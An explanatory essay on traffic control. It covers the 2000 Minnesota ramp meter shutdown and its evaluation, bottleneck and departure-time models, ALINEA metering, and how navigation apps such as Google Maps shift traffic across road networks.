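Atlanta's ramp meters changed traffic too little to show how drivers respond to them. Minnesota offers a better test because in the autumn of 2000, its legislature made the state transportation department switch off every ramp meter around Minneapolis and Saint Paul for almost eight weeks. The freeways slowed down, so the meters had been doing what their engineers intended. But drivers no longer had to wait at the entrances, and the engineers had given that waiting little weight.

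### How holding cars back can help

When too many vehicles reach a freeway bottleneck, such as a busy merge, a queue forms and fewer vehicles an hour get through than just before it formed. *Ramp metering and freeway bottleneck capacity* (Zhang and Levinson, 2010) measured this drop at 27 bottlenecks in the Twin Cities. With the ramp meters off, flow fell by an average of 5.5 percent after a queue formed, and by between 2 and 11 percent at individual sites.

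Even a small drop in capacity can cause a lot of waiting. Suppose a bottleneck can carry 4,000 vehicles an hour while traffic moves freely, but only 3,800 once a queue has formed. For two hours, 4,200 vehicles an hour arrive, 1,000 of them from nearby ramps and the rest from farther up the freeway. In the third hour only 3,000 arrive, 800 of them from the ramps. Without meters, the queue grows to 800 vehicles and takes the whole third hour to clear. Meters that hold the flow at 4,000 prevent a queue on the freeway, and the queues on the ramps grow to only 400 vehicles and clear in 24 minutes.

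| Over the three hours | Without meters | With meters |
|---|---|---|
| Total waiting | 1,200 hours | 480 hours |
| Average wait, drivers from the nearby ramps | 6 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Average wait, drivers already on the freeway | 6 minutes | None |

The meters cut total waiting by more than half, but the ramp drivers wait longer than before. If the bottleneck could pass 4,000 vehicles an hour even with a queue behind it, total waiting would be 480 hours with or without the meters, and the meters would only change who waits.

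On the real freeways, meters reduced breakdowns from 1.2 to 0.4 per bottleneck each afternoon. When a queue formed, about 3 percent more traffic got through the bottleneck than without meters. Zhang and Levinson point out that a shorter freeway queue also delays fewer drivers who want to leave before the bottleneck, because it blocks fewer exits.

### Chicago, Minnesota and ALINEA

Engineers in Chicago began metering freeway entrances in the early 1960s. Minnesota installed its first meter in 1969, on Interstate 35E, and added others slowly until the 1990s, when new roads had become expensive and unpopular. By 2000 it had about 430 in the Twin Cities.

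A meter can follow a timetable or respond to traffic. Scariza, Toledo and Ben-Akiva, in *Evaluation of Coordinated and Local Ramp Metering Algorithms Using Microscopic Traffic Simulation*, describe ALINEA, which Papageorgiou and colleagues published in 1991, as the most widely used feedback rule for a single ramp. It relies on a detector in the freeway just past the ramp, which measures *occupancy*, the percentage of time that a vehicle is above it. Occupancy rises as traffic gets denser. At each update k, ALINEA sets the number of vehicles an hour that the meter will release:

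r(k) = r(k−1) + K × [target occupancy − measured occupancy].

K determines how strongly the meter reacts. The target is slightly below the occupancy at which traffic tends to break down.

Suppose the meter is releasing 900 vehicles an hour, the target occupancy is 20 percent and K is 70 vehicles an hour for each percentage point. The detector measures 23 percent. The new rate is 900 + 70 × (20 − 23) = 690, so the meter releases a car about every 5.2 seconds instead of every 4. If occupancy then drops to 19 percent, the rate rises to 760.

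The rule doesn't need a demand forecast, because it corrects itself when traffic is heavier or lighter than expected. But it contains no term for the number of people waiting on the ramp. If occupancy stays above the target, ALINEA keeps lowering the rate however long the queue gets.

A later version, ALINEA/Q, also calculates the lowest rate that will keep the ramp queue within a set limit, and uses whichever rate is higher. Suppose a ramp has room for 40 cars, 38 are waiting and 13 more will arrive in the next minute. The meter must release at least 11 in that minute, or 660 an hour, even if ALINEA alone would release only 500 an hour. Cruder systems switch the meter off when the queue gets too long. Scariza and colleagues warn that this can make traffic oscillate, as the released cars jam the freeway, the meter restricts entry, the queue grows and the meter switches off again.

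Minnesota's system had no such limit. It coordinated groups of ramps to keep flow at each bottleneck below a threshold, usually about 2,220 vehicles per lane per hour, and tightened the meters further if a queue formed on the freeway. In a 2001 simulation that Scariza and colleagues cite, Kwon and colleagues compared it with the systems in Colorado and Seattle. Minnesota's system produced the least congestion on the freeway and the longest queues on the ramps.

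Scariza and colleagues simulated four metering rules on a stretch of freeway with four entrances. With entrances 2,000 feet apart and fairly heavy traffic, ALINEA cut travel time by 7.6 percent for drivers already on the freeway but more than doubled it for drivers who entered by the ramps. Total travel time rose by 7.9 percent. Across the 64 combinations of rule and traffic conditions, total travel time fell in only 2. The researchers caution that the simulated stretch was short, so ramp drivers had little distance to make up the time they lost. Drivers in the simulation also could not avoid a long queue by using another ramp or a local street.

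### Choosing when to leave

Drivers can also avoid a queue by traveling at another time. The economist William Vickrey modeled this choice in 1969, and *The Bottleneck Model* (Small, 2015) reviews how the idea developed. In the model, drivers weigh time in the queue against the inconvenience of arriving early or late. A common approximation, based on Small's 1982 estimates, is that a minute in the queue is twice as bad as arriving a minute early and half as bad as arriving a minute late.

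Suppose 6,000 commuters must reach work by 9:00, and all pass a bottleneck that lets through 4,000 an hour. The rest of the trip takes no time, and each minute of arriving early is half as bad as a minute of queuing. Getting everyone through takes 90 minutes, so the first commuter arrives at 7:30, with no queue but 90 minutes early, which is as bad as queuing for 45 minutes. In equilibrium, nobody can do better by leaving at another time, so everyone is equally badly off. The commuter who arrives at exactly 9:00 isn't early, so they must have queued for 45 minutes.

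The average commuter spends 22.5 minutes in the queue and arrives 45 minutes early. Queuing is therefore only half of the burden, and the other half, arriving early, doesn't show up in any measurement of travel time. Small notes that the split is exactly even only in the simplest version of the model.

Now suppose an improvement lets 5,000 vehicles an hour through. At first, people leave home when they always did. Eventually they realize they can leave later and still be on time, and the rush shrinks to 72 minutes.

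| Average per commuter, in minutes | Before | Improved, old departure times | Improved, new departure times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the queue | 22.5 | 13.5 | 18 |
| Time early at work | 45 | 54 | 36 |
| Total burden, counting early time at half | 45 | 40.5 | 36 |

A designer whose reward counts only queuing predicts a saving of 9 minutes and gets 4.5. If the reward also counts early arrival, the designer predicts 4.5 minutes and gets 9. People respond the same way in both cases, so the choice of reward determines whether their response looks like a loss or a gain.

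Metering this single bottleneck would only move the queue to the ramp, since the bottleneck's capacity doesn't drop when a queue forms. Vickrey instead proposed a toll that varied with the time of day, which would replace the queue without changing when anyone arrived at work.

### A wider road that makes commuters worse off

With two bottlenecks, a meter can help even if neither loses capacity in a jam. Richard Arnott, André de Palma and Robin Lindsey showed this in 1993 in *Properties of Dynamic Traffic Equilibrium Involving Bottlenecks, Including a Paradox and Metering*. In their model, two groups of drivers use a corridor and can choose when to travel but not which route to take. Widening the upstream bottleneck can raise total travel costs, because it relieves congestion there but adds even more downstream.

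In a variant of the example, half the commuters live far out and pass an upstream bottleneck before they reach the original one, which still lets through 4,000 an hour. The other half live closer in and join the road between the two bottlenecks. The upstream bottleneck lets through 3,000 an hour until the state widens it to 4,000.

| | Upstream capacity 3,000 | Upstream capacity 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
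| First far commuter arrives at work | 7:24 | 7:30 |
| First near commuter arrives at work | 7:48 | 7:30 |
| Burden on each far commuter | 48 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Burden on each near commuter | 36 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Average burden | 42 minutes | 45 minutes |

The narrow road had forced the far commuters to spread their trips over a longer period, which left the near commuters more room at the second bottleneck. Once the state widens the road, the far commuters leave home later and crowd into the second bottleneck with everyone else. They gain 3 minutes each, and the near commuters lose 9. A meter that released 3,000 vehicles an hour from the upstream road would reverse the near commuters' loss but make the far commuters worse off.

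Extra capacity makes people worse off on average, as in Braess's network, but here the effect comes from drivers changing their departure times, and nobody changes route. A designer who let simulated drivers reroute but fixed their departure times would miss it.

### The dispute in Minnesota

Streets.mn's *Metering Motoring*, a history by the transport researcher David Levinson, recounts how the meters became the Twin Cities' main transport controversy. Traffic kept growing through the 1990s, and by the end of the decade some drivers waited 20 minutes or more at a ramp. The engineers did not consider ramp delay an important measure. They reasoned that if the freeways carried more traffic at higher speeds, fewer people were using slower roads, so total delay must be falling. In 1999, the state's chief ramp-meter engineer told a newspaper that drivers without a faster alternative should "change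 jobs or change houses."

Dick Day, a state senator from a rural town outside the metered area, campaigned to shut the meters off. The transportation department commissioned three university studies, none of which involved turning off a meter, and its engineers predicted that a shutdown would be catastrophic. The legislature ordered a shutdown anyway in May 2000. The department hired outside consultants for the study and kept many of its own metering engineers out of it.

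For the *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2001), Cambridge Systematics collected data for five weeks with the meters on, from September 11 to October 15, and for five weeks with them off, between October 16 and December 8. The consultants took no traffic data in the first week of the shutdown, to give drivers time to adjust. All the meters were turned off, but the consultants took detailed measurements only in four corridors they considered representative. Other traffic management, such as cameras and message signs, kept running.

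### Slower freeways and empty ramps

Without meters, freeway volume in the peak periods fell by 9 percent, or about 1,275 vehicles per corridor. Travel time over an average stretch of nine miles rose by 22 percent, from 10.8 to 13.2 minutes. The wait at the ramps, which had averaged 2.3 minutes, practically disappeared.

The consultants could not trace all the missing vehicles. Bus ridership and traffic on the parallel roads they monitored barely changed. On eastbound Interstate 94, volume rose between 2:30 and 3:15 p.m., which suggests that some commuters left early to avoid the congestion. The consultants thought that others had probably moved to streets outside the study or had given up their trips.

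To compare the two kinds of delay, Cambridge Systematics multiplied each change in time by the number of vehicles it affected. In an average corridor and peak period, the meters saved 590 hours on the freeway and cost 516 on the ramps, a net saving of about 74 hours. Applying the same arithmetic to each corridor and direction gives very uneven results:

| Freeway, direction and peak | Minutes saved on the freeway | Minutes added at the ramp | Net hours saved by meters |
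|---|---|---|---|
| I-35E south, morning | 3.6 | 2.2 | 600 |
| I-494 south, morning | 4.9 | 2.8 | 540 |
| I-94 west, morning | 3.0 | 1.3 | 340 |
| I-94 east, afternoon | 2.6 | 1.3 | 300 |
| I-35E north, afternoon | 0.5 | 1.2 | −40 |
| I-494 north, afternoon | 1.3 | 3.7 | −170 |
| I-35W north, morning | 0.8 | 3.1 | −240 |
| I-94 west, afternoon | 3.0 | 2.8 | −320 |

The freeway was faster with the meters on along all of these routes, but on half of them drivers lost more time waiting at the ramps than they saved on the freeway. The engineers' inference that a faster freeway meant less total delay was therefore unreliable. Many drivers seem to have noticed the differences. During the shutdown, travelers on I-35W tended to believe their trips had become shorter, while travelers on I-494 tended to believe theirs had become longer.

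This calculation somewhat understates the benefits of the meters because it leaves out time lost beyond the measured stretches. Congestion also worsened during the shutdown on some unmetered freeways farther out, and the consultants did not count this.

Their estimate of what the whole system was worth in a year depends mostly on other effects:

| Effect of the meters over a year | Amount | Value |
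|---|---|---|
| Average travel time | 25,121 hours saved | $0.2 million |
| Unexpected delay | 2,583,620 hours avoided | $25.4 million |
| Crashes | 1,041 avoided | $18.2 million |
| Emissions | 1,161 tons avoided | $4.1 million |
| Fuel | 5.5 million gallons more used | −$8.0 million |

The benefits total about $40 million, while the meters cost $2.6 million a year to run. About 99 percent of the time saved is unexpected delay, which reflects how much travel times vary from day to day. The reduction in average travel time saves only about 100 hours per working day across the entire region. Zhang and Levinson remark that engineers often treat safety and reliability as secondary objectives, even though these benefits may exceed the reduction in delay.

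The fuel estimate is the weakest in the table. The consultants assumed that slower traffic burns less fuel and ignored the extra fuel that cars burn when they keep braking and accelerating. Studies in four other areas found that meters cut fuel use by 6 to 13 percent.

### How much the shutdown can prove

The hundred-to-one ratio between the two kinds of time is somewhat suspect. The consultants measured reliability by the standard deviation of travel time, roughly how far a typical trip departs from the average. In an average corridor, the meters reduced it by 1.90 minutes on the freeway but increased it by 1.85 minutes on the ramps. Multiplying by the number of vehicles, as before, gives a gain of 457 hours on the freeway and a loss of 414 on the ramps. The net gain of 43 hours is smaller than the 74 hours gained in average travel time. The huge regional figure for reliability therefore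 seems to come from how the consultants extended their measurements to other corridors, which they classified by similarity to the four they had studied.

*Travel Time Variability After A Shock*, an analysis of several Twin Cities freeways in the afternoon peak, also found that metering generally made travel times less variable. But it estimated the benefit of lower variability at about 37 percent of the benefit from shorter average times. Reliability probably improved, but the claim that it accounts for nearly all of the time saved is much less certain.

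The size of the increase in crashes depends on a seasonal correction. The consultants counted 261 peak-period crashes on metered freeways with the meters on and 476 with them off, a rise of 82 percent. Part of the rise was seasonal, as the days were getting shorter and the weather worse. In 1998 and 1999, crashes rose by an average of 44.5 percent between the same two parts of the autumn. A similar rise in 2000 would have produced 377 crashes, and the actual number was 26 percent higher.

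The seasonal correction is based on only two earlier autumns. If the season alone would have raised crashes by 60 percent in 2000, the increase attributed to the shutdown would shrink to 14 percent. Still, the result is plausible. Sideswipes tripled even after the seasonal adjustment, as one would expect if cars were entering the freeway in bunches, and eight studies of other metering systems found that metering reduced crashes by an average of 32 percent.

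The study had no comparison region. All the meters in the Twin Cities were turned off at once, so anything else that changed between September and November could have affected the results. The consultants found that speeds differed between wet and dry days, but pooled both in their main comparison. A similar metropolitan area that kept its meters running would have shown how much traffic normally slows at that time of year.

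Zhang and Levinson handle this problem better in their study of bottlenecks. They compared the shutdown with the same seven weeks of 1999, leaving out days with snow, heavy rain or abnormal traffic after an accident. They also compared the weeks just before the shutdown with the same weeks a year earlier. The meters were on in both years, and the 11 bottlenecks with usable data showed no significant difference, so growth in traffic is unlikely to explain the loss of capacity. This is good evidence that meters raise the capacity of bottlenecks, but it doesn't show whether drivers save time once their wait at the ramp is included.

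The shutdown was also short. Levinson and Sheikh (2002), in *Traffic Equilibration*, found that weekly changes in traffic volume were larger than before the shutdown and grew as it went on, although they had expected the changes to shrink as drivers settled into new habits. The consultants therefore measured traffic while people were still adjusting. Drivers might eventually have found better routes and hours, which would make the meters look less valuable. On the other hand, bus operators worried that passengers would gradually switch to cars, because buses no longer had the advantage of bypassing ramp queues. Because the shutdown was temporary, it also gave people no reason to move house.

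### Long trips and short trips

A driver waits at a meter once but saves time on every mile of freeway afterward. With an average wait of 2.3 minutes and an average saving of 2.45 minutes over nine miles, a driver breaks even after about eight and a half miles. *Ramp Meters on Trial* (Levinson, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) found that on northbound Route 169 in the afternoon, trips of more than three exits gained from the meters, while shorter ones lost. The paper concluded that metering is generally good for freeway traffic but may not shorten whole trips once ramp delay is included. A follow-up, *Evaluating Effectiveness of Ramp Meters* (Levinson and Zhang, 2004), again called for a control rule that explicitly considers ramp delay.

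Some drivers benefited from the faster freeway without waiting at a meter. According to the consultants' surveys, 46 percent of peak-period travelers in the four corridors didn't normally encounter a working meter. Some started their trips outside the metered area, and some used the bypass lanes for carpools. The people who lived farthest out were the most likely to say that traffic had worsened during the shutdown, and the least likely to want the shutdown to continue. The benefits in the Twin Cities mostly went to the far commuters, whereas the meter in the earlier example with two bottlenecks held them back for the benefit of the near ones.

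Drivers adapted to these incentives. *Estimation of Demand Response to Ramp Metering* (Zhang and Levinson, 2002) estimated the meters' effect on demand from freeway traffic counts. When the meters were on, people postponed short non-work trips, such as shopping, until the meters were off for the day. During the shutdown, they postponed long non-work trips instead, because the freeways were slow at peak times.

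Zhang and Levinson report that freeways generally carried more trips but fewer vehicle-kilometers when the meters were off. A controller rewarded for vehicle-kilometers would favor metering, and one rewarded for the number of trips would favor turning the meters off. Neither number measures what the trips were worth to the people who made or postponed them.

### The four-minute cap

The old meters had worked by the engineers' measure, since the freeways carried more traffic at higher speeds with them on. That measure left out the people waiting on the ramps, whose time was as valuable as anyone else's and whose complaints could get the meters switched off. Even so, most drivers surveyed in the four corridors during the shutdown wanted to keep metering in some form. About 70 percent wanted the system modified, about 10 percent wanted it back as it had been, and about 20 percent wanted it off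 for good.

The state turned meters back on in December 2000, but it left some off and ran the rest with faster release rates and shorter hours. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Mn/DOT Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2002) summarizes a second study, from autumn 2001. Freeway speeds were 5 to 10 percent lower than under full metering a year earlier, travel times were 5 to 10 percent longer, and safety had not returned to its earlier level. Yet support for a complete shutdown had fallen from 21 to about 14 percent, which the department attributes to the limits on waiting.

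In March 2002, the state began introducing an automated system that adjusts the meters every 30 seconds based on freeway traffic and the length of the ramp queues. Over time, the state adopted a rule that nobody should wait more than four minutes at a ramp. The results from 2001 are only indirect evidence about this cap, because they come from the interim system and from a comparison of two different years, but they suggest that shorter waits slowed freeway traffic somewhat.

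Simulations have produced similar results. Kwon and colleagues' comparison of Minnesota, Colorado and Seattle showed that limiting ramp queues can make the freeway less efficient. In a 1999 simulation of Boston, which Scariza and colleagues also cite, Hasan found that controlling the queues always improved the performance of the whole system. These findings are compatible because Hasan's measure also counts the drivers on the ramps. Years later, Levinson's impression was that the transportation department's staff disliked the new approach and that residents seemed happier with it.

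## Navigation services and the effect of advice on traffic

A ramp meter can make a driver wait, but a navigation service such as Google Maps or Waze can only recommend a route. Drivers may ignore the recommendation, and people who don't use the service never see it. The population response therefore includes how many people follow the advice.

### Forecasts that depend on who follows them

Suppose two identical roads lead to the same place, and 1,000 drivers set out every hour on the hour. A trip takes 10 minutes plus 0.02 minutes for each driver in that hour's group who picks the same road, so an even split gives everyone a 20-minute trip. One morning 600 drivers happen to take the first road and 400 the second, for trips of 22 and 18 minutes. A navigation service records these times and recommends the second road to the next group. Drivers who don't follow its advice split evenly between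 the two roads.

| Drivers who follow the service | Forecast for the recommended road | Actual trip there | Average trip, both roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 minutes | 20 | 20 |
| 200 | 18 minutes | 22 | 20.4 |
| 500 | 18 minutes | 25 | 22.5 |
| 1,000 | 18 minutes | 30 | 30 |

If all 1,000 drivers follow the advice, the first road is empty an hour later and looks ideal, so the whole next group goes there and also takes 30 minutes. The service could prevent this by recommending each road to half of its users. A forecast of 20 minutes would then be correct for both roads, however many people followed the advice. *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (Krall, 2021) instead considers making the information that drivers receive less precise.

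Even perfect forecasts would leave a problem if the service is rewarded for reducing each user's own travel time. *Negative externalities of GPS-enabled routing applications* (Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen, 2016) studies what happens as more drivers use such services. The team's slides, *Negative Externalities of GPS-Enabled Applications*, go through the calculation step by step for ten units of traffic and three possible routes. All ten units start on the route that is quickest when empty, which becomes so congested that the second route is quicker. Some of the traffic moves there, and the process continues until it reaches the user equilibrium, where no user could save time by switching.

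On the Braess network with 4,000 drivers, each trip would take 65 minutes if no driver knew about the new link. A service that showed each driver the fastest available route would lengthen every trip to 80 minutes, even though every recommendation was correct.

### Local streets in Los Angeles, main roads in Italy

In Thai and colleagues' model of Los Angeles, drivers without an app know little about minor roads and prefer big ones, while app users take the fastest route. As the share of app users grew, average travel time and total mileage fell, but traffic rose in the cities beside the highways because app users left the highways to avoid congestion.

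A later version of the work, quoted in Boing Boing's *GPS routing increases city throughput by shifting traffic jams onto residential streets* (2018), estimates that apps could add 340,000 vehicle-miles an hour to local roads, tripling their traffic, while reducing traffic on high-capacity roads by only 10 percent. Total mileage fell, so the high-capacity roads must have lost more than 340,000 vehicle-miles an hour. They therefore carried at least 20 times as much traffic as the local roads to begin with, and a small share of it was enough to overwhelm residential streets. This would count as a success for a service rewarded for shorter travel times, because people who live on those streets affect its reward only when they drive.

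*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues, 2026) found that traffic shifted the other way, from small roads to large ones. The researchers simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome, using trips from vehicle tracking data and routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom. For each service, they raised the share of vehicles following its routes from zero to 100 percent in steps of ten percentage points, and ran each step ten times with a different random choice of vehicles.

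| | Share of CO₂ emitted on main roads, from no use to full use | Road segments in use, at full use | CO₂ per vehicle in heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 18% to 36% | 12–14% fewer | Lowest when 70–80% of vehicles follow a service |
| Milan | 10% to 26% | 4–7% fewer | Google Maps and TomTom: 19–22% lower at full use. Bing and Mapbox: lowest at 60–70% |
| Rome | 26% to 34% | 10–14% fewer | Lowest at 20–70%, depending on the service |

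The main roads make up only about 6 percent of each network. In Rome, four of the six services eventually raised emissions above the level without navigation, including Bing Maps by 9.1 percent and Google Maps by 2.2 percent. In light traffic, the services mostly cut emissions at every level of use.

Cornacchia and colleagues report that the benefits generally vanish once more than 60 to 80 percent of drivers follow the services, though their results vary. In Milan, Google Maps and TomTom still worked best when everyone followed them, and only in Rome did emissions end up above their starting level. The researchers attribute Rome's worse result to the services sending drivers to roads that were already full, whereas in Florence the services moved drivers to a main road that had been only moderately busy.

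Tests on an artificial grid support this explanation. When all vehicles traveled between the same two points, the fastest-route advice concentrated them on fewer streets, but emissions kept falling. When two streams of traffic crossed in the middle, the improvement leveled off. Concentration is therefore harmful mainly where it makes vehicles obstruct each other. TomTom's eco-routing, which weighs fuel use for each trip separately, showed much the same pattern as the other services.

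The Los Angeles and Italian results conflict largely because the teams made different assumptions about drivers without an app. Thai's team assumed they stick to big roads, so apps could only spread them out. Cornacchia's team multiplied the expected travel time on each road segment by a random number between 1 and 5, then had these drivers take the route with the lowest total. This scatters them over many small streets, so apps concentrate them. Real drivers without an app probably do some of both, and without data on how they choose routes, neither study can establish whether apps would spread out or concentrate a particular city's traffic.

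The Italian simulations also used routes based on typical traffic, so the services could not react to the jams they caused. Cornacchia and colleagues expect ongoing feedback between services and drivers to worsen concentration. Feedback could also reduce concentration, because a service that detects a jam on the main road will send later drivers elsewhere. Either outcome is plausible, since the hourly example above shows that such corrections can overshoot.

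*Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics* (2024) found a lower optimal level of use in another simulation. Traffic improved when 30 to 60 percent of drivers followed routes that changed with conditions. The simulation modeled congestion like an infectious disease, with jammed roads spreading it to others before they recovered. Congestion spread least, relative to how fast it cleared, when 40 percent of drivers followed these routes.

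### Google Maps users in Salt Lake City

Google's own researchers report much more favorable figures. In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, Arora, Cabannes and colleagues (2021) simulated a December day in 2020 on a Salt Lake City network of 45,000 road segments. In the baseline, vehicles took routes that Google had observed from phones. The researchers then picked vehicles at random, in proportion to actual use of Google Maps, and gave each the fastest route according to simulated traffic, which they updated every ten minutes.

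These vehicles saved an average of 6.5 percent of their travel time and 1.7 percent of their CO₂ emissions. Among those whose route changed, the savings were 12.5 and 3.4 percent, which suggests that about half of the users were already on the route the service would have chosen.

The averages cover only the vehicles that received new routes and leave out any time gained or lost by everyone else, who kept their old routes. They therefore show whether the app saves its users time, but not whether traffic as a whole improves. The study also excluded trips longer than 20 minutes, which are the most likely to involve a detour off a crowded highway.

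Some of the study's choices probably made the savings look too small. Many of the baseline drivers may already have been using navigation, and the simulated service could not change a route once a trip had begun. Arora and colleagues also expected larger savings once traffic recovered from the pandemic. The Italian results make that less certain, because the benefits in heavy traffic depended on how many people used a service.

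### Ten cities, on alternating days

Google has since tested a different kind of advice on real roads in ten large US cities over six months. The service tried to keep traffic away from bottlenecks instead of giving each user the fastest route. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes the experiment, which the company published in *Nature Cities*.

In each city, the researchers selected roughly 100 road segments that were regularly congested. They then changed how the routing software weighted these segments so that it would more often recommend other routes with similar travel times and types of road. Requiring similar roads should stop the software from sending highway traffic down residential streets, as happened in Los Angeles. The change altered the recommended route for less than 2 percent of the trips that Google observed.

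The modified software ran across a whole city one day and the normal software ran the next, which researchers call a *switchback* design. If Google had instead modified the routes of randomly chosen users and compared them with other users on the same day, the comparison group would have received most of the benefit, because drivers who stay at a bottleneck speed up when others leave it. Researchers might then have wrongly concluded that the new advice did harm.

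These were the median estimates:

| | Change on days with modified routes |
|---|---|
| Speed on the targeted segments | About 2% faster |
| Fuel consumption rate on the targeted segments | 0.5–1.0% lower |
| Speed on all affected segments | About 0.35% faster |
| Speed on all affected segments, at the busiest times | 0.5% faster |

The affected segments include those that received the diverted traffic. In Atlanta, vehicles moved from the central highway to many roads around the edge of the region, each gaining only a little traffic. Arora and Kreidieh estimate that the change could cut greenhouse gas emissions by thousands of tons per city per year.

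A driver who spends five minutes on targeted segments would save only about six seconds. But the policy needs no new roads or signals, and people who have never installed the app benefit too. The evidence is stronger than a simulation's because it comes from real drivers who were free to refuse the advice, so the result already includes the effect of refusals.

Speeds on road segments do not show whether the diverted drivers lost time. If all driving took place on affected segments and became 0.35 percent faster, while 2 percent of trips took a slower route, those trips would have to take about 17 percent longer to cancel the total saving. If only a tenth of all driving took place on affected segments, an increase of less than 2 percent would cancel it. The software chose alternatives with similar travel times, so a net saving is likely, but a reward based on segment speeds alone would not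 guarantee one.

Cornacchia and colleagues had argued that experiments on this scale are very difficult to run, partly because a company sees only its own users and drivers would have to consent. Arora and Kreidieh don't mention asking drivers for consent.

### What alternating days can detect

A switchback captures effects that appear and fade within a day. If drivers with a competing app noticed that a bottleneck was moving faster and took the space Google's users had left, the effect would appear in that day's speeds. Alternating days also controls well for gradual changes such as the seasons, because treated and untreated days are spread equally over the six months. With strict alternation, if one Monday uses the modified software, the next Monday uses the normal software.

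*Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) tested the switchback design on internet traffic. Two similar network links ran different treatments at the same time, which provided a reliable estimate for comparison. A simulated switchback, which used only one link's results for each day, was accurate. But the interference arose mainly during congested hours on isolated links, so little of it could last until the next day, whereas people's habits last longer.

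In the one-road example, an improvement that raises R from 4 to 5 shortens the trip from 35 minutes to 32.2 once traffic has grown in response, a saving of 2.8 minutes. Now suppose the improvement operates only every other day, and people decide whether to travel based on the average trip time. About 5,260 people an hour then travel, whether or not the improvement is operating that day. The trip takes just over 31 minutes on improved days and just over 36 on the others, so the experiment would measure a saving of 5.3 minutes, nearly double the saving from a permanent improvement.

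The reported saving is even larger than the 5 minutes a designer would predict with fixed demand, because the new travelers are also on the road on untreated days. Those days have no extra capacity for them, so traffic is slower than it was before the experiment began. Both kinds of day include the added traffic, so comparing them doesn't reveal the delay caused by induced demand.

Route changes can escape detection in the same way. A commuter who avoids a crowded highway out of habit has little reason to reconsider when it is 2 percent faster on alternate days. If the highway were faster every day, some of these commuters might gradually return. Habits can also make an experiment understate a benefit. A driver who discovers a good route on a treated day may use it again the next day without being told to, which improves traffic on the comparison days.

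In the one-road example, induced demand cancels the same share of a small saving as of a large one. It could therefore also reduce Google's average speed gain of 0.35 percent, even though a gain that small will persuade hardly anyone to buy a car. The experiment is good evidence of the advice's immediate effect but almost no evidence of how much of that effect would last.

A longer test could leave the modified software on in some cities for a year or more and compare them with similar cities that kept the normal version. With only ten cities, differences between their economies could easily hide an effect this small. An easier check is whether traffic on the untreated days slowed over the six months more than trends elsewhere would predict.

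### Leading a few drivers

Cornacchia and colleagues assume that commercial services optimize each request separately, because the services can't enforce or predict compliance. Under this assumption, services can't bring traffic to the system optimum. Google's experiment shows that a service can still move traffic closer to it. How much closer depends on the road network when few drivers follow the advice.

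Researchers call this *Stackelberg routing*, after an economic model in which a leader acts first and others then do what is best for themselves. Here the leader is a service that chooses routes for the drivers who follow it, and everyone else takes the fastest remaining route. Aswani and Tomlin used this framework in *Game-Theoretic Routing of GPS-Assisted Vehicles for Energy Efficiency* because, they note, devices that minimize individual travel times can increase the average travel time.

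The number of drivers who follow a navigation service's advice can matter a great deal, as Pigou's two roads show with 1,000 drivers and the short road at either full or half width. The service sends its followers down the long road, which always takes 60 minutes, until it reaches the best possible split between the roads.

| Drivers who follow the service | Average trip, wide short road | Average trip, narrow short road |
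|---|---|---|
| None | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 10% | 54.6 | 60 |
| 30% | 47.4 | 60 |
| 50% | 45 | 60 |
| 75% | 45 | 52.5 |

With the wide road, the advice achieves more than a third of the possible saving when only 10 percent of drivers follow it. Everyone was already on the short road, so nobody is left to take the followers' place when they leave. With the narrow road, half of the drivers had been using the long road, and one of them switches to the short road each time a follower leaves it. The advice therefore achieves nothing until more than half of all drivers follow it.

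The speed gains in Google's ten cities show that other drivers did not immediately fill all the space on the targeted segments. Because the experiment used alternating days, it does not show whether they would do so under a permanent policy.

#### Asking for a sacrifice

In the table's first column of results, followers who take the long road spend 60 minutes while others take as little as 30. The service can narrow this gap by giving only partial weight to the delay each driver causes others. If it counts half that delay and everyone follows its advice, 667 drivers take the wide short road and the gap falls from 30 minutes to 20. The average trip is then 46.7 minutes, which achieves 89 percent of the possible saving.

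Çolak, Lima and González (2016), in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, used mobile phone records to study travel patterns in five real cities. They similarly found that when a central system chose the routes, giving moderate weight to the common good was enough to save a significant amount of travel time.

However, the possible saving may be small. The review *The impact of digital navigation on travel behaviour* describes a modeling study of Rio de Janeiro around the 2016 Olympics. During the Games, drivers who kept to their usual routes took up to 7 percent longer than they would have with either selfish or altruistic advice. Most of the benefit came from better information, and it is unclear whether asking drivers to be altruistic would have added much, so such a city has little reason to send anyone on a slower route.

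A service that tries to influence drivers has to account for whether they will accept each suggestion. *Acceptable Planning* (2019) did this in a plan for Los Angeles County, where apps could reach 10 percent of peak-period drivers. Its software picks the suggestion with the greatest expected energy saving, which is the saving if the driver accepts multiplied by the chance of acceptance. A route that saves a liter of fuel but has a 5 percent chance of acceptance has a lower expected saving than one that saves a fifth of a liter and has a 50 percent chance.

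A navigation company can estimate these chances from its records of which route each user took. But it collected those records while recommending the fastest routes, so they may not reliably predict how people will behave once it starts recommending slower ones. This is the Lucas critique applied to compliance. Users who notice the change may ignore the advice or switch to a competitor. Vosough and Roncoli (2024) address whether users will accept longer trips for the sake of others in *Achieving social routing via navigation apps*.

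*Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*, the 2025 work on a Braess network, models drivers as simple programs that learn from experience which route suits them. A recommender chooses what these programs observe as they learn, and in simulations it can steer them to the system optimum. The result shows that influencing how drivers learn can substitute for controlling their routes. It is weaker evidence about human drivers, who can work out that a service is steering them and stop following its advice.

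### Closed streets and false reports

People who never asked for advice also respond to it. In 2017, navigation apps repeatedly sent highway drivers through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, until residents could not get out of their driveways. *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities*, an earlier version of the study by Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues, describes this case. In October 2024, drivers who followed Google Maps around a highway queue in the Italian mountains got stuck in local villages.

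Leonia responded in January 2018 by closing about 60 streets to nonresidents at rush hour. Such a closure can work even if police rarely enforce it, because navigation services add access restrictions to their maps and stop recommending the closed streets. But if drivers use the next town's streets instead, that town has a reason to close them too. A designer who predicted travel times with all the local streets open would then overestimate the app's benefit.

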